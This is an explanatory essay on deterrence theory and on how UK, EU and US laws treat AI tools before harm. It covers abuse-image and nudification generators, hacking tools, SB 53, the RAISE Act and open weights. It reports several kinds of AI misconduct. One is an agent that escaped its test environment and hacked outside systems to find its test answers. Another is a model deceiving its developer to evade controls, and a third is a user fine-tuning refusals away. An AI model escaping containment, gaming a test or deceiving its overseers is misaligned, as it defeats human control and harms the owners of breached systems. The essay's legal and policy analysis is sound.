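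The state can use both approaches, and Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that this is generally better than relying on either alone. If the company already expects to pay £1,000 a year in damages on average, a fine of just over £20,000 is enough. Damages also give companies a reason to avoid dangers that inspectors would find hard to check, such as oily rags left in a cupboard.

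### When a fine is not enough

If inspectors found only one offending company in 500, the fine would have to exceed £2.5 million, more than the company has. The state would then have to inspect more often, close the company down or threaten its managers with prison.

In *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1985), Shavell argued that prison is for cases like this, where the fine needed to deter someone would exceed what they own. This is more likely when people are poor, have a good chance of escaping punishment or stand to gain a lot from the crime. A fine only moves money from one person to another, but prison spends it. Keeping one prisoner in England and Wales cost an average of £53,801 in 2023–24, according to the Independent Sentencing Review's *Final report and proposals for reform* (2025). In theory, a court should therefore take all of an offender's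 money before sending them to prison. English courts take much less, because sentencing guidelines aim to leave people enough to live on.

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, uses murder to show how little fines alone could deter crime. The median American household headed by someone under 35 had a net worth of about $9,000, and about 42% of reported murders led to a prison sentence. If the worst penalty for murder were losing all one's assets, a killer with that net worth would lose about $3,780 on average. Most people would not kill for any amount of money, but an heir or a drug dealer might gain far more than that from a death.

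### Why intent matters for deterrence

People who intend harm are more likely to cause it, as the comparison of murder with manslaughter showed, and they are also harder to deter. A man who wants his rival dead gains something from the death, so it takes a bigger threat to deter him. He can also choose a time and place with no witnesses. A careless hunter gains nothing from shooting his friend, so a small threat may be enough to make him careful.

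Evidence of intent also helps a court work out what happened. Shavell imagines a hunter who shoots his companion and says he was firing at a deer. A witness saw a deer but could not tell where the hunter was aiming. If the hunter stood to profit from the death and had been planning it, he probably took careful aim at his companion. A clear video of the shot would let the court judge how dangerous it was without knowing his plans.

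A fine that would worry a user might be a business expense for a dealer, so deterrence is another reason to punish possession with intent to supply more than simple possession.

Intent is only a rough guide to danger, though. A drunk driver doing 90 mph past a school is extremely dangerous even if they don't want to hurt anyone. A planned murder can also be easier to solve than a random one, because the police can start by looking for people with a motive.

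### Punishing people before they succeed

Suppose a gunman has an even chance of hitting his target, and a 40% chance of going to prison if the law punishes what he did. If only killing were a crime, his chance of prison would be 20%, because he would miss half the time. Punishing misses too raises it to 40%. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, made this the main deterrence argument for punishing attempts. Doubling the sentence for killing would raise the expected punishment by the same amount, but that is impossible if the sentence is already life. Punishing attempts also takes fairly little extra police work, because police who hear shots have to look for the gunman anyway.

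Punishing failed attempts can deter crime because many criminals are not sure that they will succeed. Someone might accept the risk of prison in return for a successful robbery, but not if a failed one could also put him in prison. *Punishing Attempts*, a section of a criminal law textbook, credits the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart with refuting the old objection that criminals ignore the penalty for failing because they expect to succeed.

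Preparation offences give police even more time. As Callaghan said of drug dealing, police rarely catch a sale in progress, but a dealer may carry his stock for hours.

The drawback of acting early is that police know less about whether harm would follow. A man who buys poison may never use it, or may use it only to kill rats. Shavell therefore accepts lighter punishment for an attempt interrupted early, or none at all if it is very doubtful that the person would have gone on. The argument for full punishment is strongest for what Ashworth calls a complete attempt, such as when someone has already put poison in a victim's drink.

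### Leaving an attacker a reason to stop

*Marginal deterrence* means threatening a heavier punishment for a worse crime, so that someone already committing a crime has a reason not to go further. Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, two founders of deterrence theory, discussed the idea in the eighteenth century.

If kidnapping and murder carried the same sentence, a kidnapper could kill the only witness without risking a longer one. Suppose he has an 80% chance of conviction if he releases the hostage and a 60% chance if he kills the hostage. If kidnapping carries 20 years, releasing the hostage means an average of 16 years in prison. The sentence for murder would have to be more than about 27 years to make killing the worse choice for him. Putting more police on cases in which the hostage dies would also discourage killing.

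People often use the same argument to defend lighter sentences for attempted murder. If the sentences were equal, a man who had wounded his victim would face no extra punishment for killing him. Shavell replies that the state could reward stopping more directly, by punishing interrupted attempts in full but letting off people who abandon them, which is close to what German law does. It could also punish a second attempt more than the first. If a first shot brought five years whether or not it killed, and killing with a second shot brought ten, a gunman who missed would have a good reason not to fire again.

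These schemes work only if courts can tell what happened. A man who ran away because he heard a siren will claim that he changed his mind. Giving a lighter sentence whenever the victim survives is cruder, because it also benefits gunmen who missed, but it is much easier to apply.

But marginal deterrence may deter fewer lesser crimes, because the state has to punish them less severely to leave room for heavier sentences for more serious crimes. The argument also assumes that an attacker knows the sentences and thinks about them at the time. This is plausible for a kidnapper who has days to decide, but much less so for a man in a knife fight.

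### When officials get the risk wrong

If the inspectors are mistaken and the true chance of a chemical leak is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is only £1,000 a year, so every £5,000 valve wastes £4,000. The company may know this, but it will fit the valve to avoid the fine. A rich company that faced only damages would rightly leave the valve out. Officials could easily miss the mistake, because they would see many valves and hardly any leaks.

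Regulators can reduce this problem by sticking to precautions that are easy to judge and check. They can require a hotel to have sprinklers and marked exits, but would struggle to say how much firewood it should keep in the basement. Shavell would replace some regulation with fines for actual harm or taxes on expected harm, so that officials would not have to work out how each business should behave. A fine would not work for the small chemical company, which could not pay for £10 million of damage. A tax of £10,000 a year that it could avoid by fitting the valve would work, but only if officials had estimated the risk correctly.

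Bans are less precise because they also stop harmless uses. Suppose 10,000 people own a chemical that is worth £50 a year to each of them, and one person a year misuses it, causing £200,000 of harm. A ban would cost the owners £500,000 a year to prevent £200,000 of harm. If each misuse caused £2 million of harm, a ban that everyone obeyed would be well worth it. But people who plan to hurt someone are the least likely to obey. If the ban stopped only one misuse in five, it would prevent an average of £400,000 of harm a year, which is less than the £500,000 it would cost harmless owners.

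It can be better to wait if the people likely to cause harm will be easier to identify later. If police cannot tell which gun owners will threaten someone, one option is to let people carry guns and punish those who draw them. This is a poor option if the first sign of danger is likely to be a shooting, and it would be far more dangerous with plague bacteria.

### Catching more people or punishing them longer?

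In theory, a government can save money by catching fewer criminals and punishing them more harshly. A 40% chance of 5 years in prison and a 10% chance of 20 years both give an average sentence of 2 years, but the second needs far fewer police.

A one-in-four chance of 20 years in prison deters as well as a certain 5 years only if criminals dislike 20 years four times as much as 5. Shavell accepts that they may not, because the shame and shock of prison come mostly at the beginning and people care less about the distant future. If the first year feels twice as bad as the second, a certain year in prison is more frightening than a 50% chance of two years.

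Research strongly suggests that the chance of getting caught deters crime more than the punishment does. *Five Things About Deterrence*, from the US Justice Department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, calls it a "vastly more powerful deterrent". Gormley (2024), in *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing*, a review for the Sentencing Council, found no robust evidence that more severe sentences deter more crime. The Independent Sentencing Review reached a similar view of the trend towards longer sentences in England and Wales. This fits the evidence on drug suppliers, for whom extra years in prison seem to achieve little.

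The chance of catching offenders could be much higher. According to the American foundation Arnold Ventures, police often solve fewer than 15% of property crimes. The book chapter *Deterrence* recommends hiring more police, or using them better in high-crime areas, rather than relying on long sentences.

Most of this evidence is about the chance of arrest. There is much less on whether a higher chance of conviction or prison after arrest has the same effect. The severity of punishment may matter more for some crimes than others. Gormley suggests studying planned or profitable offences, such as fraud, illegal dumping and gun smuggling. Companies are probably easier to deter than street criminals, because they can find out the penalties and compare them with the cost of obeying the law.

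A possession offence raises the chance of arrest only if police can realistically find the object. Parliament has doubled the maximum sentence for carrying a knife in public, and on this evidence the increase probably deterred fewer people than a higher chance of getting caught would have. More searches would raise that chance, but they would also burden people who are stopped and have no knife.

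## How do current laws treat AI tools that have not yet caused harm?

Some laws punish people for making or having an AI tool before anyone has used it, mostly when the tool was built for a crime such as producing images of child abuse. General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, fall under different laws. The European Union and California require the largest developers to assess or disclose serious dangers, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. A developer that fails to comply can be fined even if its model has never harmed anyone.

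### Generators of child abuse images

In Britain it is a crime to make, have or share an image of child sexual abuse, even a computer-generated one, but it has been legal to have the software that generated it. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train an ordinary image model further on large numbers of abuse images, or on pictures of one child, and sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, found a web page linking to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims.

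Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make or adapt a tool for generating, or helping to generate, child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The tool can be a program, a data file or an online service. Drug law punishes suppliers more severely than users, but the maximum sentence for every offence under section 72, including possession, is five years.

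The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for, so it probably does not cover an ordinary image model that a determined user could manipulate into producing an abuse image. The government has said that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but section 72 contains no exemption for them. A difficult case would be a developer who removes every safeguard from a model and advertises that it will draw anything. The section contains no guidance on how a court should decide what such a tool is for.

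Prosecutors do not have to prove that the holder planned to generate anything. Suppose a man buys a second-hand hard drive containing hundreds of image models, one of which was trained on abuse images. He has a defence if he proves that he did not know what the model was and had no cause to suspect it. That should be easy if the file name gave no hint. If the name was a strong hint that he overlooked, he is guilty and can face up to five years in prison for what is really carelessness.

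Section 28 of the Misuse of Drugs Act gives couriers a similar defence, and in *Lambert* the House of Lords decided that they need only point to some evidence for it. Courts could read section 72 the same way. But they have let Parliament put the full burden of proving a defence on people who carry knives, so it is hard to predict how they will read section 72.

A person who received a generator without asking for it also has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Neither defence covers a person who made or adapted a generator, presumably because that is hard to do by accident.

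Five years is a long maximum sentence for possessing a file that nobody has used. The best justification is that making many of these tools has already caused harm, because training a model on photographs of abuse exploits the children in them again. It is also hard to think of an innocent reason for wanting a model that produces abuse images of a named child. Both points are weaker for a tool that only makes drawings of imaginary children, which section 72 also covers.

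American courts protect private possession more. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) explains that a federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that people have a constitutional right to possess AI-generated abuse images at home, as long as the images depict no real person and never leave the house. Judge John Lee, who gave the ruling in *United States v. Anderegg*, seemed uneasy about it and invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the 1969 and 2002 precedents that led to it. If Americans may keep such images, a law against possessing the software that makes them would probably be hard to defend in the United States, unless the software reproduced real children.

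Like the new knife offence, section 72 is probably not yet in force. The official text still marked it as prospective in late August 2026, although *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gave 29 June as the start date for the whole Act.

Section 77 of the Act creates a separate offence of running, maintaining or moderating an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, twice the maximum for having or selling a generator. A service provider who does not know what users are doing does not commit this offence. Section 77 also still had no start date in late August.

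### Generators of fake intimate images

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers tools that make fake intimate images of adults, often by removing the clothes from an ordinary photograph. It has been in force since 29 June 2026, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on using it. The maximum sentence is three years.

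Unlike section 72, the section on fake intimate images of adults does not punish possession of the tool. A man with a "nudification" app on his phone commits no offence until he uses it to make an image of someone without her consent, or asks somebody else to make one. Parliament made both acts crimes in 2025. The difference between the sections makes sense because adults can consent to such images and children cannot. It is also generally legal to possess a fake nude image of an adult, but a crime to possess an abuse image of a child.

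Section 99 also has a clearer test for deciding what a tool is for. A tool counts as a generator of fake intimate images if a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would think it was one. Suppose a company sells an app as a way to preview swimwear, but its advertisements and customer reviews are all about undressing classmates. A jury could convict the seller without deciding what he intended. But the test could also catch a naive developer who never noticed what everyone else could see the tool was for.

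A developer has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make images without consent. The section does not list these steps, but they might include checking that the user is the person in the photograph. Someone who sells a tool that generates child abuse images has no equivalent defence, because no safeguard could make such a tool acceptable.

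The reasonable-person test means section 99 could apply to some general-purpose models. Most people would not think an ordinary photo editor was for making fake nudes, even if a few users managed it. But if a general image model became well known for making fake nudes of strangers and its developer did nothing, a jury might think the developer was now supplying it for that purpose. The developer would then need to prove the defence.

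Companies can be guilty of either offence, and so can directors and managers who consented to or connived at it. According to Kingsley Napley, section 250 now makes a company criminally liable for any offence a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. That may matter for an app company whose head of product decides to add an undressing feature.

### Police, regulators and testers

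The exemptions in the two sections are almost identical. People have a defence if they can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. The defence is mainly for the police, but its wording is not limited to them. A mother who found a generator on her son's computer and took the computer to a police station could probably rely on it. Paul Clarke had no such defence when he handed in a shotgun.

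The security and intelligence services have a defence when doing their jobs, as does Ofcom, the communications regulator, when enforcing online safety law. Internet companies commit no offence by carrying traffic automatically. A company that hosts a banned tool without knowing what it is must remove the tool promptly once it finds out.

To find out whether a model will refuse to produce an abuse image, AI developers have to try to make it produce one, and succeeding is a crime. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked" from running such tests or faced "significant legal risk" if they did, so they could not tell when their safeguards had failed.

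Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a defence for people they have authorised to test technology. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. The government intends the scheme for technology companies and child safety charities, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, though some campaigners wanted it to do more.

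Ministers have had this power since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until they make the regulations and authorise particular testers. The defence can apply to offences under section 72 but not section 99, although ministers can add section 99 later. The omission rarely matters, because a tester can legally possess a nudification app. But a researcher who built one to study it would have to rely on the defence of preventing crime or show that they had taken all reasonable steps against misuse.

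### The European ban

The EU banned some of the same tools from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The new wording, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), bans marketing, deploying or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A parallel rule covers child sexual abuse material.

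The EU ban applies to what a system generates, whatever its builder's purpose. Taken literally, it might make a general image model illegal for producing a single banned picture. But according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), companies may still put a system on the market if it has adequate technical protection against such use, such as a way of detecting abuse. Developers of general models therefore need to take precautions under EU law that English law requires only if a reasonable person would think the tool was for making fake nudes.

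The penalty is a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million. The ban carries no prison sentence. It does not apply to individuals who use a system for purely personal purposes, though they may be breaking national criminal laws.

Fines do not deter companies that regulators cannot find. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU when the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is not surprising for a new law, and the number may fall once regulators act.

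### Hacking tools

Britain already has a law against hacking tools. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, covers any "article" for use in hacking, including a program or electronic data, so it would cover an AI model trained to break into bank accounts. The maximum sentence is two years.

The section depends on the person's state of mind more than either of the new image offences do. Its main rules are:

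- It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article while *intending* that someone will use it to commit a computer crime.
- It is an offence to supply an article while *believing that it is likely* that someone will use it in this way.
- It is an offence to obtain an article in order to commit a computer crime with it, or to pass it on for that use.

Downloading a password cracker out of curiosity is legal, but downloading it to read an ex-wife's email is a crime even before the program is used. This resembles the distinction between simple possession of a drug and possession with intent to supply, except that simple possession of a password cracker is legal. Most hacking tools also have legitimate uses, since security staff use them to attack their own systems and find weaknesses.

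In 2018 a court sentenced Goncalo Esteves, from Essex, to two years in prison for computer misuse and money laundering. He ran a website where hackers could check whether antivirus software would detect their malware, and he sold programs to help them hide it. Prosecutors did not need to show what each customer went on to do.

The "likely" test is the most troublesome part. Taken literally, it could make a criminal of anyone who releases a popular AI model, since they must expect at least a few users to try hacking with it. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance narrows the test by listing what prosecutors should consider: whether the developer designed the article mainly for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, whether many people use it lawfully, and how much thought the supplier gave to who would get it. On that last factor, posting an attack program on an open forum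 looks worse than sending it to a vetted list of security professionals.

That is sensible, but it leaves honest researchers dependent on prosecutors' judgement. They have campaigned for years for a defence written into the Act. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was working on one for researchers who find and report security flaws. The researchers' main worry is the separate offence of unauthorised access, so a new defence might not change section 3A.

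### General-purpose models in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk if it is unusually capable.

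Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It does not have to show that the model has harmed anyone or that the developer intended harm. It can fine a developer only for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, but that test applies to the breach rather than to any danger from the model. The Commission could therefore fine a company that forgot to report an incident,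 even if the company meant the public no harm.

The EU presumes that an AI model is dangerous if it was trained with more than a set amount of computing, much as Singapore presumes that someone with more than two grams of heroin is a dealer. Computing and weight are both easy to measure, but they are only rough signs of what the law is concerned about. A mistaken presumption is much worse for a heroin user, who may be convicted of trafficking, than for the developer of a harmless model, who has to run tests and fill in forms.

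### California's argument about acting before harm

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage.

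The main dispute was over when the state could punish a developer. Earlier drafts let the attorney general seek penalties for breaking these rules even if no harm had occurred. The AI developer Anthropic objected in July 2024, arguing that the science of AI safety was too new for officials to know which precautions worked. It wanted developers to write their own plans and to be liable if a disaster happened and their plan was poor.

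Anthropic was relying on one of Shavell's reasons for waiting until harm occurs, which is that companies may understand a risk better than the government does. Supporters of early penalties could answer that no company could pay for a disaster that killed thousands of people, just as the small chemical company could not pay for its leak.

The legislature mostly accepted Anthropic's argument. Under the final bill, the attorney general could seek these penalties only if a breach had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, but could still ask a court to order a company to stop. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

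### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It also applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, roughly those of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must also publish a report on each new model and protect employees who raise concerns.

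Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Some incidents count even if nobody is hurt. For example, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a much higher risk of catastrophe.

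California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, such as failing to publish a document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about risk, or not following the company's own framework. The law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California can therefore punish developers before any harm occurs, but for much narrower wrongs than under the early drafts of SB 1047. A company that openly accepts a high risk and releases a dangerous model exactly as its framework allows has probably not broken SB 53.

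In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The two sides disagreed about what the framework meant, and neither had to show that the model had harmed anyone. One weakness of this kind of law is that a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

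The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million. As with fines for a missing safety valve, a small penalty can still deter companies if they are likely to have to pay it, and they may care more about the publicity than the money.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended Act follows California's approach and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will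 oversee developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. It also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them, though not those protecting children. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act would take an Act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

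### The laws compared

Most of these laws use a design already used for guns, knives or germs, but the duties on general-purpose models are closer to safety regulation than to possession offences. The table lists maximum penalties.

| Object | Forbidden act | State of mind | Defence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator of child abuse images (UK, section 72, probably not yet in force) | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying it | No intent to generate images needed | For possession or supply, no knowledge and no cause to suspect; unrequested and not kept too long (possession only); preventing crime | 5 years in prison |
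| Generator of fake intimate images (UK, section 99) | Making, adapting or supplying it | What a reasonable person would think the tool was for | All reasonable steps against misuse; preventing crime | 3 years in prison |
| Hacking tool (UK, section 3A) | Making, adapting, supplying or obtaining it | Intending a computer crime or, for supply, believing one is likely | None written into the section | 2 years in prison |
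| AI system that makes child abuse images, or intimate images without consent (EU) | Putting it on the market or into service, or using it | No intent to harm needed | Adequate safeguards; for images of adults, explicit consent | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk (EU) | Failing to test it, reduce its risks, report incidents or secure it | Intentional or negligent breach of the rules | Persuading the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
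| Largest models (California, SB 53) | Failing to publish or report, misleading the public, or breaking one's own framework | No intent to harm needed | For false statements, good faith and reasonableness | $1 million per violation |
| Largest models (New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | No intent to harm needed | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |

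## Does the difference between possession and intent help in regulating dangerous AI capabilities?

The difference helps a great deal with people who misuse AI models, but much less with the companies that make them. A man who downloads a model to help him rob a bank and a curious student with the same file differ in intent, much as a drug dealer and a user do. The company usually means no harm, cannot tell which of its users do, and cannot get the file back once strangers have copied it. For the most dangerous models, governments therefore have to judge what a model can do before its release, much as American law makes laboratories register before they handle plague bacteria.

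### Four steps from release to attack

Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and publishes its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run a copy without the company's help or knowledge. Callum downloads them and trains his copy further until it no longer refuses criminal requests and writes convincing ransom demands. He uses it to break into a chain of dental clinics, locks their patient records and demands £200,000.

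| Step | Harm so far | Who means harm | Legal design that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the weights | None, but a new risk | Nobody | Licence or safety duties |
| Callum downloads them | None | Callum, if he already has a plan | Intent-based offence |
| Callum adapts the model | None | Callum | Intent-based offence |
| Callum attacks the clinics | Locked records, lost money, perhaps missed treatment | Callum | Ordinary criminal law and damages |

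When the company publishes the model, it hopes that programmers will use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, but it knows that a few strangers will use it to exploit flaws in other people's. Safety duties like those in the EU and California apply to the company then, and a government could also require a licence before publication. An offence that requires wanting to cause harm would not apply.

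Callum commits no crime if he downloads the file out of curiosity, but if he already plans to extort money, he is probably guilty under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act of obtaining a hacking tool to commit a crime. In practice nobody would notice the offence, because his download looks the same as everyone else's.

Adapting the model still harms nobody, but it leaves evidence of intent. Callum's computer now holds the old ransom notes he used for training, a list of clinics and a model that refuses no requests, which point to his purpose as wraps and scales do in a drug case. He has probably not gone far enough for attempted blackmail, and the maximum under section 3A is only two years. That is oddly low, given that a man who keeps a kitchen knife in a drawer to frighten a neighbour will face up to seven years once the new knife offence is in force.

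After the attack, prosecutors can use much heavier charges. Blackmail carries up to 14 years in prison in England, and a hacker who intentionally or recklessly creates a significant risk of deaths can be sentenced to life even if everyone survives. The clinics could sue Callum, but he probably could not pay them. Suing the company would be harder, because courts are reluctant to blame one person for what another freely chose to do.

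Criminal offences are of little use against Callum if the police cannot reach him. If he lives in a country that ignores extradition requests, only a rule about publication could have protected the clinics.

### What carries over from drug law

If a million people download an AI model with dangerous capabilities and a hundred of them plan crimes, a law against possessing it would criminalise 9,999 harmless people for every dangerous one. An offence of possessing it with intent to commit a crime would not apply to the harmless people, just as drug law would not punish users if only possession with intent to supply were illegal.

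Such an offence also lets police act early. If they search Callum's flat while he is adapting the model, they can arrest him before any clinic loses its records, just as they arrested Elis Kola before he had sold anything. The evidence may be better than in a drug case, because people who adapt models tend to leave notes, training files and long records of what they typed. Some of it will mislead, since a novelist may want a realistic ransom note and a teenager may boast about attacks he could never carry out.

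In drug law, quantity can help prove intent, since a kilo of heroin suggests dealing. Quantity does not help with an AI model, because one copy of a file can become a thousand in a few minutes. A rule like Singapore's, which presumes that anyone holding more than two grams of heroin intends to traffic it, would have nothing to measure. The computing thresholds in AI law measure how powerful a model is, so they do not show what its holder intends to do with it.

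### Where the comparison breaks down

A private person almost never has a lawful reason to keep heroin, but most people who want a flaw-finding model have a lawful reason to use it. The clinics' own technicians, for example, could use it to find and fix the weakness before Callum exploits it.

The harmful intent also belongs to a different person and usually arises later. A dealer intends his customer to take the drug, which is where the danger lies, whereas the company intends repairs. Callum may not think of extortion until a year after the release, and nobody at the company will know that he exists.

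Police can seize drugs, guns and knives, and a chemical firm can recall a faulty batch. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw an AI model from the market, but that does nothing about copies people have already downloaded. Any rule that depends on stopping the spread of a model's weights has to apply before they are published.

The last difference is the size of the worst case. Suppose the model is worth £200 a year to each of its million users, or £200 million in all, and that the hundred criminals each cause £500,000 of damage, or £50 million. Publication is then well worth it. Now add a one in five chance each year that somebody uses the model to shut down a payment system, at a cost of £1 billion:

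£50,000,000 + 1/5 × £1,000,000,000 = £250,000,000 a year

The expected harm now exceeds the benefit, although the ordinary criminals are no more numerous or dangerous than before. The answer depends on one rare event whose probability nobody can estimate well. Drug policy rarely faces this problem, because the harm from drugs comes from many separate sales.

### Reckless supplier, precursor seller or toolmaker?

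A company that publishes a model with dangerous capabilities can foresee that someone will misuse it. Whether that makes the company reckless depends on whether taking the risk was reasonable. The company looks reckless if its own tests showed that the model could break into hospital systems and it published the weights the next day, but not if it first gave software makers several months to fix the flaws the model could exploit.

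England has no general offence of recklessly supplying something dangerous. The closest is probably section 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, under which a person can be guilty of doing something that could help others commit crimes, believing that one or more of those crimes will happen and that the act will help. A company that fully expects a few of its million users to turn to hacking comes close to fitting that description. It would have a defence if it acted reasonably, so the question, as with recklessness, would be whether its conduct was reasonable.

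Sellers of chemical precursors, the ingredients of drugs and explosives, are a better comparison, because their products, like AI models, have mostly lawful uses. Someone in Britain who supplies a listed drug ingredient commits an offence if they know or suspect that the buyer will use it to make drugs illegally. Members of the public need a licence to buy strong hydrogen peroxide, which bomb-makers use, and shops have to report suspicious purchases. Rules like these suit a company that keeps a model on its own computers and sells access, since it can check customers, notice odd requests and close accounts. They do not suit published weights, because people can download and use them without dealing with the company.

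A company that publishes a model's weights would be somewhat like a toolmaker. People don't blame a crowbar manufacturer for burglaries, partly because a burglar without a crowbar would find something else. The comparison is fair for a weak model that tells people what they could easily look up. It becomes less fair as the model supplies more of the skill, as in the case of Callum, who could not have broken into the clinics on his own.

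In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue for holding AI developers to a stricter standard than toolmakers. They compare a language model that falsely accuses a real person of crimes to a defectively designed product. They would make its designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, with duties to filter harmful material, test the model thoroughly and keep updating it as new problems appear. A company that publishes its model's weights can do the filtering and testing beforehand, but it cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

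### Regulating uses or regulating capabilities

The dispute over California's SB 1047 was part of a wider debate about whether to regulate the uses of AI or its capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for concentrating on uses. They point out that a marketing department and a fraudster may ask a model for the same persuasive email, so the model has no means of distinguishing them. They would put most defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and better-protected software. They also think that trying to restrict a capability to a few people or organisations would concentrate power and leave everyone else badly prepared when it spread anyway. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the outcome, has urged Congress to punish harmful uses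 and not to regulate the building of models.

Supporters of regulating capabilities can answer that punishing misuse depends on catching the user and does nothing about harm that happens before a model has any users. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent in a security test, without any misuse by a customer, had used an unknown flaw to get out of its test environment and onto the internet (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Over five days it broke into several outside computers to get into Hugging Face, an AI software company, apparently to look for the answers to its test.

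In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested a compromise: regulating how the few companies that spend the most on developing AI manage risk in general. They argued that the computing used to train one model is a poor sign of danger, and that rules for every use would burden thousands of harmless businesses. California's SB 53 partly takes this approach, since most of its duties depend on a developer's revenue.

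Punishing misuse works reasonably well for fraud, where each crime is fairly small and the victim usually notices, but much less well for attacks on hospitals or payment systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the email still applies to these attacks, because finding a flaw looks the same whether the person means to fix it or exploit it. But that is mainly a reason not to expect the model to distinguish the two intentions, whereas a supplier who knows its customers has a better chance of doing so.

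### The argument over open weights

Publishing weights lets a hospital run a model without sending patient records to another company, lets researchers examine how the model works, and means small firms do not have to depend on a handful of suppliers. Withholding a model also achieves little if a rival has published one that is just as capable. In the example above, if four-fifths of the £250 million of harm would have happened anyway with other models, publication adds only £50 million, well below the benefit.

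The main objection is that anyone can train the safeguards away, as Callum did, and the company can neither see nor stop it. Developers can at least measure the danger before they publish a model. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these copies were still weaker than o3, a model it already sold access to but whose weights it had not published. Models have improved so much since then that the same test could well produce worrying results now.

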